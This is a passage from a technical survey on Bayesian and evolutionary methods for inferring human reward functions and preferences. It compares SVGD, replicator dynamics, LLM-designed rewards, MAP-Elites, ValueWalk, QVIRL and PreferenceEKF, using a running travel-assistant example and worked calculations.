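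For ordinary SVGD, the particles' densities are usually not known. Liu and Wang give the density of a particle after a smooth one-to-one move, so one could in principle track it from the starting distribution. But the moves depend on the particles themselves, which are then no longer independent draws from that density. One solution is to let one set of particles determine the moves and apply them to a second, independent set. The system must also calculate how much each move stretches the space around a particle, which in general requires the determinant of a $d\times d$ matrix. This is easy for ten parameters but infeasible for the millions in a neural network. The survey *Probabilistic Inference and Learning with Stein's Method* (2026) lists a variant called Stein variational importance sampling, which Han and Liu proposed in 2017.

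Nobody knows the density with which training produces a particular reward head, so HyRe cannot make this correction either. Given equal prior weights and an error rate of 27%, its weights are a proper posterior over the 100 heads, but not over all reward functions, because the equal prior weights reflect how training spread the heads.

A diverse set of hypotheses can help the system choose what to ask even without correct weights. If some hypotheses favour the flight and others favour the sleeper, the person's choice between them is evidence about which group is right.

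## Evolutionary search compared with Bayesian inference

Evolutionary algorithms also keep a population of candidates, copy the good ones and vary the copies. A fitness function scores each candidate, and candidates with higher scores leave more copies. Mutation changes the copies at random, and crossover combines parts of two candidates. In one special case, this is the same calculation as Bayes' rule. In general, though, evolutionary search finds good hypotheses without measuring how probable they are.

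### Selection as Bayes' rule

Biologists describe selection with the replicator equation. If type $i$ makes up a share $x_i$ of the population and has fitness $f_i$, its share in the next generation is

$$x_i'=\frac{x_i f_i}{\sum_j x_j f_j}$$

The discrete-time replicator equation is Bayes' rule if the shares are prior probabilities and the fitnesses are likelihoods. Harper, in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009), and Shalizi, in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009), pointed this out independently.

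Suppose the travel assistant holds 1,000 hypotheses, 200 for each of its five values of $w$, and the person books the coach. If each hypothesis leaves offspring in proportion to the probability it gave to that booking, the next 1,000 contain on average 7, 48, 200, 352 and 393 of the five values, which are the posterior weights multiplied by 1,000. Multiplying every fitness by the same factor doesn't change these averages, which is why *Redefining Fitness* (2025) equates fitness with the likelihood only up to a shared factor. The actual counts vary by chance, so selection in a finite population acts like resampling and gradually loses hypotheses in the same way, which biologists call genetic drift.

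Harper notes that Bayes' rule is narrower than evolutionary selection, because the fitness of a type may depend on the rest of the population. Some evolutionary algorithms use this dependence to preserve diversity, for example by dividing a candidate's fitness by the number of similar candidates. These algorithms no longer correspond to Bayesian inference, because the likelihood of a hypothesis never depends on how many other hypotheses resemble it. Departing from Bayes' rule in this way isn't always worse. Pathiraja and Wacker (2025), in *Connections between sequential Bayesian inference and evolutionary dynamics*, study a filter whose model of a moving target has an unknown bias. They show that a suitable dependence on the population minimises the long-run error and makes the filter's estimated uncertainty equal to that error, though only for linear models with Gaussian noise.

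Bayes' rule also uses each choice once, whereas an evolutionary algorithm usually scores every generation on the same data. After $g$ generations of selection, the population shares are proportional to the prior times the likelihood raised to the power $g$. With one coach booking and 50 generations, $w=0.9$ reaches 99.6% of the population, although its posterior probability is 39%. Pathiraja and Wacker describe a continuous version in which fitness is the log-likelihood. The population passes through the intermediate distributions used in tempering and reaches the posterior at time 1. Selection after that point counts the evidence more than once.

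### Truncation, elitism, crossover and mutation

Truncation selection keeps the best few candidates and deletes the rest. After one coach booking, the travel assistant's best two hypotheses are $w=0.7$ and $w=0.9$, and deleting the other three discards 25% of the posterior. The assistant then predicts another coach with probability 0.93 instead of 0.80. If the next booking is the fast train, the correct posterior gives $w=0.5$ a probability of 50%, but the assistant has already deleted that hypothesis. Truncation also ignores how much the candidates' likelihoods differ, so likelihoods of 0.51 and 0.49 have the same effect as 0.99 and 0.01.

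Elitism copies the best candidate so far into every new generation so that the search can't lose it by chance. This makes sense for optimisation, but if 1,000 hypotheses explain the choices almost equally well, the best one has a posterior probability of about 0.1%, while elitism guarantees it at least 5% of a population of 20.

Crossover can turn two good hypotheses into two bad ones. Suppose the person has booked a cheap coach three times and a faster, more comfortable train seven times. The weights (0.4, 0.6, 0) and (0.4, 0, 0.6) on cheapness, speed and comfort explain these choices equally well. Swapping the comfort weights produces (0.4, 0.6, 0.6), which counts the train's advantage twice, and (0.4, 0, 0), which ignores it. At $\beta=5$, the ten bookings are about 420 times less likely under the first child than under either parent, and about 9,300 times less likely under the second.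 Over many generations, swapping preserves how often each value of a weight occurs but destroys the correlations between weights.

Averaging the parents instead gives (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), which fits the bookings as well as the parents do. But averaging random pairs halves the variance of a large population in every generation. Ten generations would shrink the population's standard deviation to about 3% of its original value without any new evidence.

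Mutation without an acceptance test gives the posterior for a person whose values drift. In *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics*, Akyıldız (2017) makes this precise by showing that selection followed by mutation has the form of the prediction step in a hidden Markov model, which describes a hidden quantity that changes at random between observations. Suppose mutation replaces 20% of the travel assistant's population after every booking with random picks from the five hypotheses. If the person keeps booking the coach, the share of $w=0.9$ settles at about 59% after each mutation, or 69% before it. For a fixed utility function, the share should approach 100%. Akyıldız concludes that evolution works more like tracking than learning, because models of this kind tend to forget old evidence exponentially fast.

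An algorithm can instead keep a mutation only if it doesn't lower fitness. *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (Iacovacci, 2026) interprets natural selection in roughly this way, with each mutation as an experiment and the parent as the control. Unlike a Metropolis-Hastings test, a strict version of this rule never accepts a worse hypothesis, so the population climbs to a peak and loses the spread of hypotheses that represents uncertainty.

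A hypothesis's share of the population estimates its posterior probability only if selection is proportional to the likelihood and uses each choice once, and every other operation either leaves the posterior unchanged or corrects for its effect. Otherwise, a share of 40% may reflect the copying rules more than the evidence. A hypothesis missing from the population isn't necessarily improbable either, since the search may never have generated it. The likelihoods are still valid, so one can compare any two hypotheses in the population by multiplying each one's prior by its likelihood and ignoring their shares.

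### Evolutionary moves that sample the posterior

Population Monte Carlo keeps the evolutionary loop but weights the offspring by importance sampling:

1. Draw children from a proposal distribution built from the current parents, for example by mutating a randomly chosen parent.
2. Weight each child $U$ by $P(U)\,P(D\mid U)/q(U)$, where $q(U)$ is the probability that the current parents would produce it.
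3. Choose the next parents, usually by resampling in proportion to weight.

Any selection rule can choose the parents, because dividing by $q$ corrects for the rule's effect. Suppose truncation has left the travel assistant with equal numbers of parents at $w=0.7$ and $w=0.9$. Each child copies its parent's value with probability 0.6 and takes each of the other four values with probability 0.1.

| $w$ | Probability of producing it | Likelihood of the coach booking | Weight | Average share of the total weight |
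|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.018 | 0.18 | 0.007 |
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.119 | 1.19 | 0.048 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.500 | 5.00 | 0.200 |
| 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.881 | 2.52 | 0.352 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.982 | 2.81 | 0.393 |

The last column is the posterior, including the 25% that truncation had discarded. This works because mutation can reach every hypothesis reasonably often. Small mutations or many parameters would make the weights very uneven, as in any importance sampling. With crossover, $q$ is harder to calculate because it becomes a sum over every pair of parents, and 200 parents form 19,900 pairs.

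Differential-evolution Markov chains use an acceptance test instead of weights. Differential evolution is an optimisation method that moves one candidate by the difference between two others and keeps the move only if fitness doesn't fall. The Markov chain version proposes

$$U_i'=U_i+\gamma\,(U_a-U_b)+\varepsilon$$

where $U_a$ and $U_b$ are two other randomly chosen members of the population and $\varepsilon$ is a small random step. It then applies the Metropolis-Hastings test. Choosing $a$ and $b$ in the opposite order is equally likely, so each step is as probable as its reverse and the proposal terms cancel. A common choice for $d$ parameters is $\gamma=2.38/\sqrt{2d}$, or about 0.53 for ten. The differences automatically match the spread of the population, so nobody has to tune the step size for each parameter.

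Occasional steps with $\gamma=1$ can cross between separate peaks. For example, subtracting the speed hypothesis (0.4, 0.6, 0) from the comfort hypothesis (0.4, 0, 0.6) gives a step of (0, −0.6, 0.6). Adding this step to another copy of the speed hypothesis turns it into the comfort hypothesis. But the population must already contain a comfort hypothesis, so the method can't restore a kind that has disappeared. The differences between 50 members span at most 49 directions, so with 1,000 parameters, movement in the other directions depends entirely on $\varepsilon$.

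The same test can correct crossover. The system proposes a swap between two members of the population and accepts or rejects both children together. In the coach and train example, with equal prior probabilities, it would accept the swap about once in four million attempts.

### Reward functions written by language models

Evolutionary search is attractive when a reward function is a computer program, because programs have no gradient and no simple list of parameters. Most recent systems follow the same loop:

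1. A language model reads a description of the task and the simulator's code, and writes several reward functions.
2. Reinforcement learning trains an agent on each reward function.
3. A fitness function scores how the trained agents behave.
4. The language model sees the best programs with their scores and writes variations or combinations of them.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, the system returns the program with the highest fitness.

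Eureka (2023) made this loop well known. It kept and refined only the best program from each batch, so a weak batch could undo earlier progress. REvolve (2024) kept a population of programs. People judged the agents' behaviour, and REvolve turned their judgements into fitness scores using Elo ratings, a scoring system from chess.

Whether such a system learns values depends on step 3. In Eureka, fitness is a task score that someone specified before the search, such as how often a robot hand catches an object. The search looks for a reward function that helps an agent achieve this score, which is useful because success alone is often too rare to learn from. In *Beyond Scripted Search*, Li, Tan and Wang (2026) trained agents on ten two-handed manipulation tasks. Agents rewarded only for success succeeded 1.4% of the time on average, compared with 91.8% for agents trained with rewards found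 by the researchers' search system, ARBO. These reward functions are training aids for a goal that was already known, so if one gives points for moving the fingers towards the object, that doesn't mean anyone values the position of the fingers.

REvolve learns from human judgement, but its fitness score measures how much people like the behaviour that a reward function produces, whereas a likelihood measures how well the reward function predicts people's choices. A reward function that trains a good driver can therefore have high fitness and still mispredict which of two bad drivers people would prefer.

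### EvoNav and R2E

Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *EvoNav*, search for a reward function that trains a robot to cross a square of 12 by 12 metres among up to 20 simulated people. Full training is slow, so EvoNav evaluates its eight candidates in three stages:

- For ten generations, it compares how each candidate ranks ten recorded trajectories in each of 100 scenarios with a ranking by fixed rules, which put success first, then progress, then collisions. This needs no training.
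- For 16 rounds, it trains a small agent on each candidate for 8,000 steps, and the language model edits the programs in light of the results.
- For three rounds, it trains full agents for ten million steps each. If all eight candidates reach this stage, that is 24 full training runs.

The table shows results, in per cent, for simulated people who may change their destination on the way. CARD is another system that uses a language model to design rewards.

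| Reward function | Success | Collisions | Timeouts | Time in people's predicted paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 89.4 | 7.9 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Eureka | 86.7 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 7.3 |
| CARD | 91.4 | 6.1 | 2.5 | 7.2 |
| EvoNav, first stage only | 90.1 | 7.6 | 2.6 | not reported |
| EvoNav, first two stages | 92.9 | 5.9 | 1.4 | not reported |
| EvoNav, all stages | 93.2 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 7.7 |

Most of the gain in success came before any full training, and the last stage mainly replaced collisions with timeouts. The last column is more relevant to human values. EvoNav's robot spent nearly twice as much time in people's predicted paths as a robot trained on the hand-written reward. Pedestrians may well mind this, but the first stage's rules don't account for it, and in the later stages the language model sets the balance between the different measures. No person judged the robot's behaviour,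 so the search had no information about how much such intrusions matter.

*R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses Eureka's short memory by keeping the best five programs from the whole search. Each of its five rounds produces 16 new programs, for a total of 80. After an open first round, one prompt asks for unusual reward terms, another for cautious improvements to the best program, and a third for combinations of two good ones. The share of unusual programs falls from 12 of 16 in the second round to none in the last. The paper tests the method on 14 simulated robot tasks. Fitness is again a task score, such as forward speed for a walking robot or the success rate for a two-handed task.

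On six of the tasks, Chang and colleagues report scores relative to the benchmark's hand-written reward, which scores 1. Much of R2E's lead comes from the cabinet-opening task, where the hand-written reward works poorly. The last column is calculated from their results for the other five tasks.

| Method | Reported average, six tasks | Average without the cabinet task |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 1.46 | 1.13 |
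| REvolve, automated | 1.85 | 1.19 |
| RF-Agent (tree search) | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| R2E | 2.49 | 1.36 |

Li, Tan and Wang found the opposite order for the two older systems. On their ten tasks, Eureka had a 79% success rate and REvolve had 66%. Both comparisons replaced REvolve's human judges with automated feedback, so neither tests how well REvolve learns from people.

R2E's pool supplies parents for new programs, whereas a set of particles approximates a probability distribution, so increasing their size has different effects. Increasing the pool from 5 programs to 16 lowered the walking score from 7.3 to 3.8 and success on a pen-handling task from 90% to 56%. Chang and colleagues explain that a larger pool supplies weaker parents. Adding properly weighted particles takes more computation but generally improves the approximation, because weak hypotheses receive little weight.

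ARBO's terminology is closer to that of Bayesian inference. Its language model keeps written notes that guide the next proposals. Li and colleagues call these notes a "belief", but state that they are not a probabilistic posterior and give no calibrated measure of uncertainty.

### MAP-Elites and EvoPref

Quality-diversity search looks for many good candidates of different kinds. Its best-known algorithm, MAP-Elites, divides the possible values of a few chosen features of behaviour into a grid. It then repeatedly picks an occupied cell, mutates the candidate there and evaluates the result. The new candidate goes into the cell that matches its behaviour if that cell is empty or holds a worse candidate.

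For the travel assistant, the features might be how often a hypothesis recommends the fastest trip and how often it recommends the most comfortable one. The grid would keep the best comfort hypothesis found so far, even if comfort had a posterior probability of only 2%. This preserves decision diversity without reserving places by hand.

The grid doesn't show how probable each cell is, because every occupied cell holds one candidate regardless of how much posterior probability the cell has. The candidate's fitness doesn't show this either. Suppose two cells have equal prior probability. In the first, 1% of the hypotheses have a likelihood of 1 and the rest have a likelihood of 0. In the second, every hypothesis has a likelihood of 0.5. The first cell's best candidate is twice as fit, but the second cell has 50 times the posterior probability.

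*EvoPref* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) uses a related method to evolve language models rather than utility hypotheses. Each candidate is an adapter, a small set of weights that changes the behaviour of a fixed model with seven billion parameters. Automated scorers rate the adapted model's helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. A population of 32 adapters evolves for 50 generations. Selection favours adapters that no other adapter beats on all three scores and, among these, the ones in less crowded regions. A separate grid of 1,000 cells stores good adapters and supplies partners for crossover. The grid's axes are the three scores, whereas MAP-Elites normally keeps behavioural features separate from the measure of quality.

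The table gives medians over 30 runs. Coverage is the share of the 50 prompt groups on which accuracy exceeded 60%, and collapse is the share of prompts with nearly identical, template-like answers. ORPO trains a single model on preference comparisons by gradient descent, and SMS-EMOA is another evolutionary method that produces a varied population.

| Method | Coverage | Collapse |
|---|---|---|
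| ORPO | 70.0% | 20.6% |
| SMS-EMOA | 78.2% | 14.1% |
| EvoPref | 82.5% | 11.0% |
| EvoPref without the grid | 71.2% | not reported |
| EvoPref without the preference for less crowded regions | 70.0% | not reported |

SMS-EMOA is the fairer comparison, because a population can cover more than a single model can. The last two rows suggest that EvoPref needs both of its diversity mechanisms. Guo and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation based on a lower bound on coverage, which they put at about 0.80. But their formula gives 0.33 with the parameter values they state, so it does little to explain the result.

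EvoPref uses human judgement only in the data behind its automated scorers, and Guo and colleagues did not test the adapters with people. On average, the final grid held 187 adapters, of which 34% favoured helpfulness, 28% favoured safety and 38% were balanced. These figures depend on the grid and the scorers, and do not estimate how many people want each kind of behaviour. To estimate that, a system would need to observe people choosing between the adapters' answers and weight each adapter by how well it predicts those choices.

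## Inference in fewer dimensions

Evolutionary search can find good reward functions without estimating how probable they are. If a system needs those probabilities for a utility function with hundreds or thousands of parameters, it can either infer a different quantity from which the reward is easy to calculate, or let the parameters vary in only a few directions.

### Sampling action values instead of rewards

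PolicyWalk, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, runs a Markov chain over reward vectors. At each step it proposes a new reward vector, solves the planning problem to find the long-run values $Q^*$, and uses these to calculate the likelihood for a Metropolis-Hastings test. The vectors the chain visits serve as an equally weighted sample from the posterior. Planning is the slow part, and the chain may have to repeat it thousands of times.

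ValueWalk, the method in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reverses the order. It proposes the action values $Q$ and calculates the reward from them with the Bellman equation:

$$R(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

$P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. The reward is the total value of the action minus the discounted value of what comes next. For example, if an action is worth 10 and leads to a state whose best action is worth 8, then at $\gamma=0.9$ its reward is $10-7.2=2.8$.

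Going from rewards to action values is harder because the value of each state depends on the values of the states after it. Value iteration, a standard method, starts from a guess and repeatedly updates the value of every state. Each pass is only guaranteed to shrink the largest error to $\gamma$ times its previous size, so reducing it a thousandfold can take 66 passes at $\gamma=0.9$ and 688 at $\gamma=0.99$, whereas ValueWalk needs one pass.

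Since the prior is a distribution over rewards, ValueWalk has to convert it into one over action values:

$$p_Q(Q)=p_R(R)\,\det(I-\gamma\bar P)$$

The matrix $\bar P$ gives the probability of moving from one state-action pair to another when the next action is always the best one. The determinant corrects for how the conversion stretches or shrinks volumes. It changes only when the best actions change, and in practice leaving it out did not significantly change the samples.

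A smooth approximation to the maximum also makes the gradient of the whole calculation easy to compute. ValueWalk uses this gradient in Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which proposes distant hypotheses that still have a good chance of passing the test. The table shows the time in seconds per effective sample, where the number of effective samples is adjusted for the similarity between successive samples in a chain.

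| Method | Grid of 9 states | Grid of 36 states | Grid of 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.0 | 246 |
| PolicyWalk with HMC | 0.80 | 4.2 | 18.4 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

With 144 states, ValueWalk was 320 times faster than PolicyWalk. HMC accounts for a factor of about 13 in this speedup, and the switch to action values for a factor of about 24. On the smallest grid, the two methods produced matching posteriors, as expected.

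ValueWalk makes each hypothesis faster to evaluate but doesn't reduce the number of dimensions, because there is one action value for every reward. On three control tasks with continuous states, where it sampled the parameters of a function that outputs action values, training took 2 to 19 hours. AVRIL, an earlier method that approximates the posterior by optimisation, took 1 to 5 minutes.

### A Gaussian over action values

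AVRIL uses variational approximation, which searches a chosen family of convenient distributions for the member $q$ closest to the posterior, usually by minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence of $q$ from the posterior. This is much faster than sampling, but $q$ can only have a shape that the family allows.

QVIRL, the method in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, uses a Gaussian family over action values. A neural network takes a state and an action and outputs a mean, a standard deviation and a short list of numbers called an embedding. Action values with similar embeddings are strongly correlated. These correlations matter because demonstrations can show how the action values in a state differ while leaving their common level uncertain.

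AVRIL keeps a distribution over rewards but only a single estimate of the action values, which makes its reward distribution too narrow. QVIRL uses three approximations to keep the uncertainty in both.

The first approximation is for the maximum in the Bellman equation, because the maximum of several Gaussian quantities is not Gaussian. QVIRL replaces it with a Gaussian that has approximately the right mean and variance. For example, if two independent Gaussian action values both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, their maximum has mean 0.56 and standard deviation 0.83. A simpler version of QVIRL instead uses the distribution of the action value with the highest mean. Here that mean would be 0, so this version would overestimate the reward at the preceding step by 0.51 when $\gamma=0.9$.

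The second concerns the probability of a choice, averaged over the uncertain action values. For two actions whose values differ by $m$ on average, with variance $v$, QVIRL uses

$$P(a)\approx\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\beta m\big/\sqrt{1+3\beta^2v/\pi^2}\right)}$$

With $\beta=2$, $m=1$ and $v=2$, this gives 0.75. Without the uncertainty it would be 0.88.

The third is in the quantity QVIRL minimises, which is the divergence of its reward distribution from the prior, minus the sum of the logarithms of these averaged probabilities. The standard variational objective averages the logarithms instead, so QVIRL's best distribution can differ from the posterior even when the family contains the posterior. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely at first, and the first gives each of ten observed choices a probability of 0.9 while the second gives each 0.5. Bayes' rule then gives the second hypothesis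 a probability of 0.3%, while an objective of QVIRL's form gives it 1.1%.

### How close QVIRL comes to the posterior

The main test used 100 random grids of 64 states, with five demonstrations of five steps in each. ValueWalk supplied 5,000 samples per grid as a reference posterior.

| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of the reward distribution from the reference | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |
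| True rewards inside the 90% interval | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Expert's action probabilities inside the 90% interval | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Distance of predicted action probabilities from the reference | 0 | 0.207 | 0.250 |

QVIRL's intervals have almost exactly the right coverage, whereas AVRIL's are badly overconfident. But the conditions were favourable, because the true rewards came from the same Gaussian that served as the prior and QVIRL was given the expert's $\beta$. The demonstrations also covered at most 25 of the 64 states, so the posterior probably stayed close to the Gaussian prior in many of the others. QVIRL's predicted actions were only slightly closer to the reference than AVRIL's.

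The extremes of the distribution were less accurate. The researchers trained policies to do as well as possible in the worst 10% of cases under each method's own posterior, then scored them under the reference posterior. This raised the worst-case score from 59.9 to 62.1 with ValueWalk, but only from 49.0 to 49.7 with QVIRL. On this scale, a random policy earns 0 under the true reward and the best policy earns 100.

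QVIRL can handle much larger problems than ValueWalk, including two Atari games with raw pixels as input. Its policies scored 19.7 on Pong and 701 on Space Invaders, compared with 20.0 and 740 for IQ-Learn, which learns a single estimate of the action values. QVIRL gave new expert actions a much higher log-likelihood than IQ-Learn did, at −2.09 against −12.43 on Pong and −5.19 against −8.99 on Space Invaders. But both games have six actions, so uniform guessing would score −1.79 per action. If the reported figures are averages per action, both methods predicted the expert's actions worse than uniform guessing would.

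No reference posterior exists for problems of this size, so nobody has checked QVIRL's intervals on them. With continuous states, QVIRL also needs an extra number to weight the prior relative to the demonstrations. Bayes' rule no longer fixes this balance, so the width of the distribution depends partly on the number chosen.

### Sampling only the last layer

A reward model can have far more parameters than any of these grids has states. Bayesian REX, a method from 2020, deals with this by training a neural network to produce features of each state, then holding those features fixed. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, $R(s)=w\cdot\phi(s)$, and only the last-layer weights $w$ remain uncertain.

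The total reward of a trajectory is then $w\cdot\Phi$, where $\Phi$ is the sum of the features along it. The system calculates $\Phi$ once for each trajectory, and a Markov chain over $w$ can reuse it for every proposal. With 64 features, evaluating a new $w$ on one comparison takes 64 multiplications, plus the Bradley-Terry formula. If the whole network could change, each evaluation would require running it on both trajectories, which would take about half a million multiplications for trajectories of 50 steps and a network with 17 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 units.

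This speed comes from treating the features as certain, so the method loses any preference that they don't capture.

### A Kalman filter over a short vector

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, allow every layer to change, but only in a limited number of directions. Their method, PreferenceEKF, writes the network's parameters as

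$$\theta=Az+\theta_*$$

The offset $\theta_*$ and the matrix $A$ are fixed, and only the short vector $z$ is uncertain. In most of the experiments, $z$ has 200 entries, so a Gaussian over $z$ has a covariance matrix with 40,000 entries. A network with 17 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 units has 5,377 parameters, and a Gaussian over all of them would need a covariance matrix with about 29 million entries.

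To choose the directions, Zhou and Biyik train the network on eight labelled comparisons for 420 steps. They discard the parameters from the first 20 steps, keep every second set after that, and use singular value decomposition to find the main directions among these 200 sets. The columns of $A$ are these directions, and $\theta_*$ is the final set of parameters. Another version uses random directions and needs no initial comparisons.

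PreferenceEKF then updates a Gaussian over $z$, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, after each comparison. It uses an extended Kalman filter, which approximates the Bradley-Terry probability by a straight line near the current mean. Let $\hat p$ be the predicted probability that the person prefers the first option, $g$ the gradient of $\hat p$ with respect to $z$, and $y$ the answer, which is 1 for the first option and 0 for the second. For one predicted probability, the update is

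$$S=g^\top\Sigma g+V,\qquad k=\frac{\Sigma g}{S},\qquad \mu\leftarrow\mu+k\,(y-\hat p),\qquad \Sigma\leftarrow\Sigma-S\,kk^\top$$

where $V$ is the assumed variance of the noise in an answer. A surprising answer moves the mean further. The update uses only the latest answer, whereas a Metropolis-Hastings move needs all of them.

The travel assistant can run the same update on its single parameter $w$. Suppose it starts with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and the person books the coach instead of the fast train. At $\beta=5$, $\hat p$ is 0.5 and the gradient is 2.5. Zhou and Biyik set $V=0.07$, which gives $S=0.32$ and $k=0.3125$.

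| Calculation | Mean of $w$ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.62 | 0.16 |
| One linear approximation | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| Five, each around the latest estimate | 0.65 | 0.13 |

Zhou and Biyik use five, which reduces the error considerably but still leaves the distribution too narrow here. One reason is that the filter uses a fixed noise variance. The variance of a yes-or-no answer is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for an even choice and falls to 0.07 only when one option has a probability of about 0.92. The filter therefore underestimates the noise in answers to close questions.

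Before each update, the filter also adds 0.0001 to the variance in every direction, as if the person's values drifted slightly. Over 60 comparisons this adds up to 0.006, about 9% of the starting variance of 0.07. Zhou and Biyik report that performance was sensitive to all three noise settings.

### Accuracy, calibration and running time

The main tests used 12 tasks from D4RL, a collection of recorded behaviour from simulated robots and mazes. Each method received the eight initial comparisons and then 60 more, which it chose by information gain. A program generated the answers from the task's true reward, and roughly 5 to 15% of them were wrong. Zhou and Biyik recorded the log-likelihood of separate test comparisons as learning progressed, and compared the methods by the normalised area under the resulting curves.

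| Compared method | How it represents uncertainty | Lead of PreferenceEKF | $p$-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEnsemble | Five separately trained networks | 0.05 | below 0.001 |
| Dropout | One network with random parts switched off | 0.25 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace | A Gaussian around the trained network | 0.21 | below 0.001 |
| LLMCMC | A Markov chain over the last layer | 0.01 | 0.064 |

PreferenceEKF was about as accurate as LLMCMC, the method most like Bayesian REX, but much faster. It took 12 minutes, compared with 355 for Laplace and 780 for LLMCMC, and was about five times as fast as DeepEnsemble. It is faster mostly because it processes each answer once, while the other methods go back over all the data at every step. When Zhou and Biyik limited the other methods to a similar amount of computation, LLMCMC still learned well, but the other three did not.

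DeepEnsemble does worse than PreferenceEKF partly because its ensemble is small. In a separate test with three runs per setting, the typical probability that DeepEnsemble gave to the correct answer rose from 0.60 with five networks to 0.73 with 100. For PreferenceEKF, this probability was 0.80 with five samples from its Gaussian and 0.77 with 100.

Choosing the questions helped PreferenceEKF very little, with a lead of only 0.01 over a version that asked random questions ($p = 0.077$). Better predictions didn't lead to better behaviour, since policies trained on rewards from each of the five methods performed similarly.

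Zhou and Biyik measured calibration in two ways. Expected calibration error groups predictions by probability and compares each group's average probability with how often its predictions were right. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. PreferenceEKF had the lowest calibration error and the second-lowest Brier score, behind DeepEnsemble, but these results come from three runs on one task.

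V-D4RL replaces the robots' measured positions and speeds with images. Here Zhou and Biyik trained an image network on 150 comparisons, froze its weights, and ran the filter in a 500-dimensional subspace of the layers that turn its features into a reward. They compared PreferenceEKF only with DeepEnsemble and Dropout, because the other two methods needed too much computation. On three tasks, PreferenceEKF performed about as well as DeepEnsemble and better than Dropout.

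### Several peaks under one Gaussian

A Gaussian has one peak, so neither QVIRL nor PreferenceEKF can represent two separate explanations of the same choices. Suppose the travel assistant's prior favours people with few concerns, and the past bookings fit equally well whether the person values cheapness and speed or cheapness and comfort. If the posterior's two peaks are far apart, minimising the usual divergence tends to place the Gaussian on one of them. The penalty for ignoring the other is only $\ln 2$, or 0.69, no matter how much depends on it. The assistant then estimates the probability that the person would choose the cramped flight over the sleeper train as about 0.95 or 0.05, when the correct value is 0.5.

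The problem doesn't arise in every model. When utility is a weighted sum of fixed features and the prior is Gaussian, the posterior after any number of Bradley-Terry comparisons has a single peak, because the log-likelihood is concave in the weights. Separate peaks can come from a prior that favours few concerns, from the hidden layers of a neural network, or from planning. In planning, the Bellman equation makes the reward a linear function of the action values only while the best actions stay the same, so each set of best actions can have its own peak.

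Zhou and Biyik tested all five methods on crowdsourced human judgements, and none predicted them well. They suggest that different people's preferences formed several peaks that the methods couldn't capture, and that a particle filter might help. But a particle filter over one shared reward function would not be enough, because the system needs a separate reward function for each person or group. If one person always books the coach and another always books the fast train, 50 bookings from each give a posterior for a shared $w$ with a single peak at 0.5 and a standard deviation of only 0.02, and more particles would just reproduce this peak more accurately.

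In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026) infer such groups together with their rewards. In a 100-state grid, they mixed ten demonstrations from an expert that sought red objects and avoided blue ones with ten from an expert with the opposite preferences. Their sampler found two groups and sorted every demonstration correctly. With three kinds of expert, it found three groups but sorted many demonstrations incorrectly, because the experts often behaved alike.

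The recovered rewards were much less accurate than the sorting. After scaling the weight vectors to length 1, the average distance between the true and recovered vectors was 1.355 for the two groups, close to the 1.414 between perpendicular vectors. Part of the reason may be that the grid contained no blue objects, so how either expert felt about them could not be inferred from their behaviour.

### Preferences outside the subspace

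A restriction on the parameters can also remove a preference entirely. Suppose the travel assistant has weights for cheapness, speed and comfort, but restricts them to

$$(0.5,\,0.5,\,0)+z\,(1,\,-1,\,0)$$

Every value of $z$ gives comfort a weight of zero. If the person keeps choosing the sleeper over an equally priced flight, the assistant can explain this only by making the weight on speed negative. At $z=0.9$, that weight is −0.4 and the predicted probability of choosing the sleeper is 0.88. The assistant predicts these choices well, but given two trips that differ only in speed, it would book the slower one.

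PreferenceEKF could lose a preference in a similar way. If comfort were zero in all eight initial comparisons, training would leave the network's weights on the comfort input at their random starting values. Those weights could then not be adjusted separately from the rest along the main directions of training. Random directions do change them, but only in fixed combinations with thousands of other parameters.

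A low effective dimension does not fully justify restricting inference to a subspace. Directions that the data do not constrain should keep their prior uncertainty, but the subspace method gives them none.

The system's own measures of uncertainty can't detect the loss, because every hypothesis they compare is missing the same information. For two sleepers that differ only in comfort, the travel assistant predicts under every $z$ that the user will choose either one with probability 0.5. Asking the user to choose between them therefore has an information gain of zero, so the assistant never asks. An exact sampler restricted to the same line would make the same prediction, so comparing the filter with that sampler would not reveal the loss.

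Good calibration on real answers isn't enough either. Suppose that, in each of a set of test comparisons, the assistant gives a probability of 0.70 that the person will choose the cheaper of two trips. In half of the comparisons the cheaper trip is also more comfortable, and the person chooses it 95% of the time. In the other half it is less comfortable, and the person chooses it 45% of the time. The overall rate is 70%, so the calibration error is zero. The assistant's Brier score is 0.21. A system that took comfort into account could reach about 0.15, but nobody would know this without building such a system.

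One partial check is to enlarge the subspace and see whether predictions improve. If they do, the smaller subspace left something out. Zhou and Biyik did this on one task, where random directions caught up with the trained ones as the number of dimensions grew. But if speed and comfort always go together in the test comparisons, adding comfort won't improve the predictions, so the test needs trips that differ in only one of them.

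## When no hypothesis in the set is right

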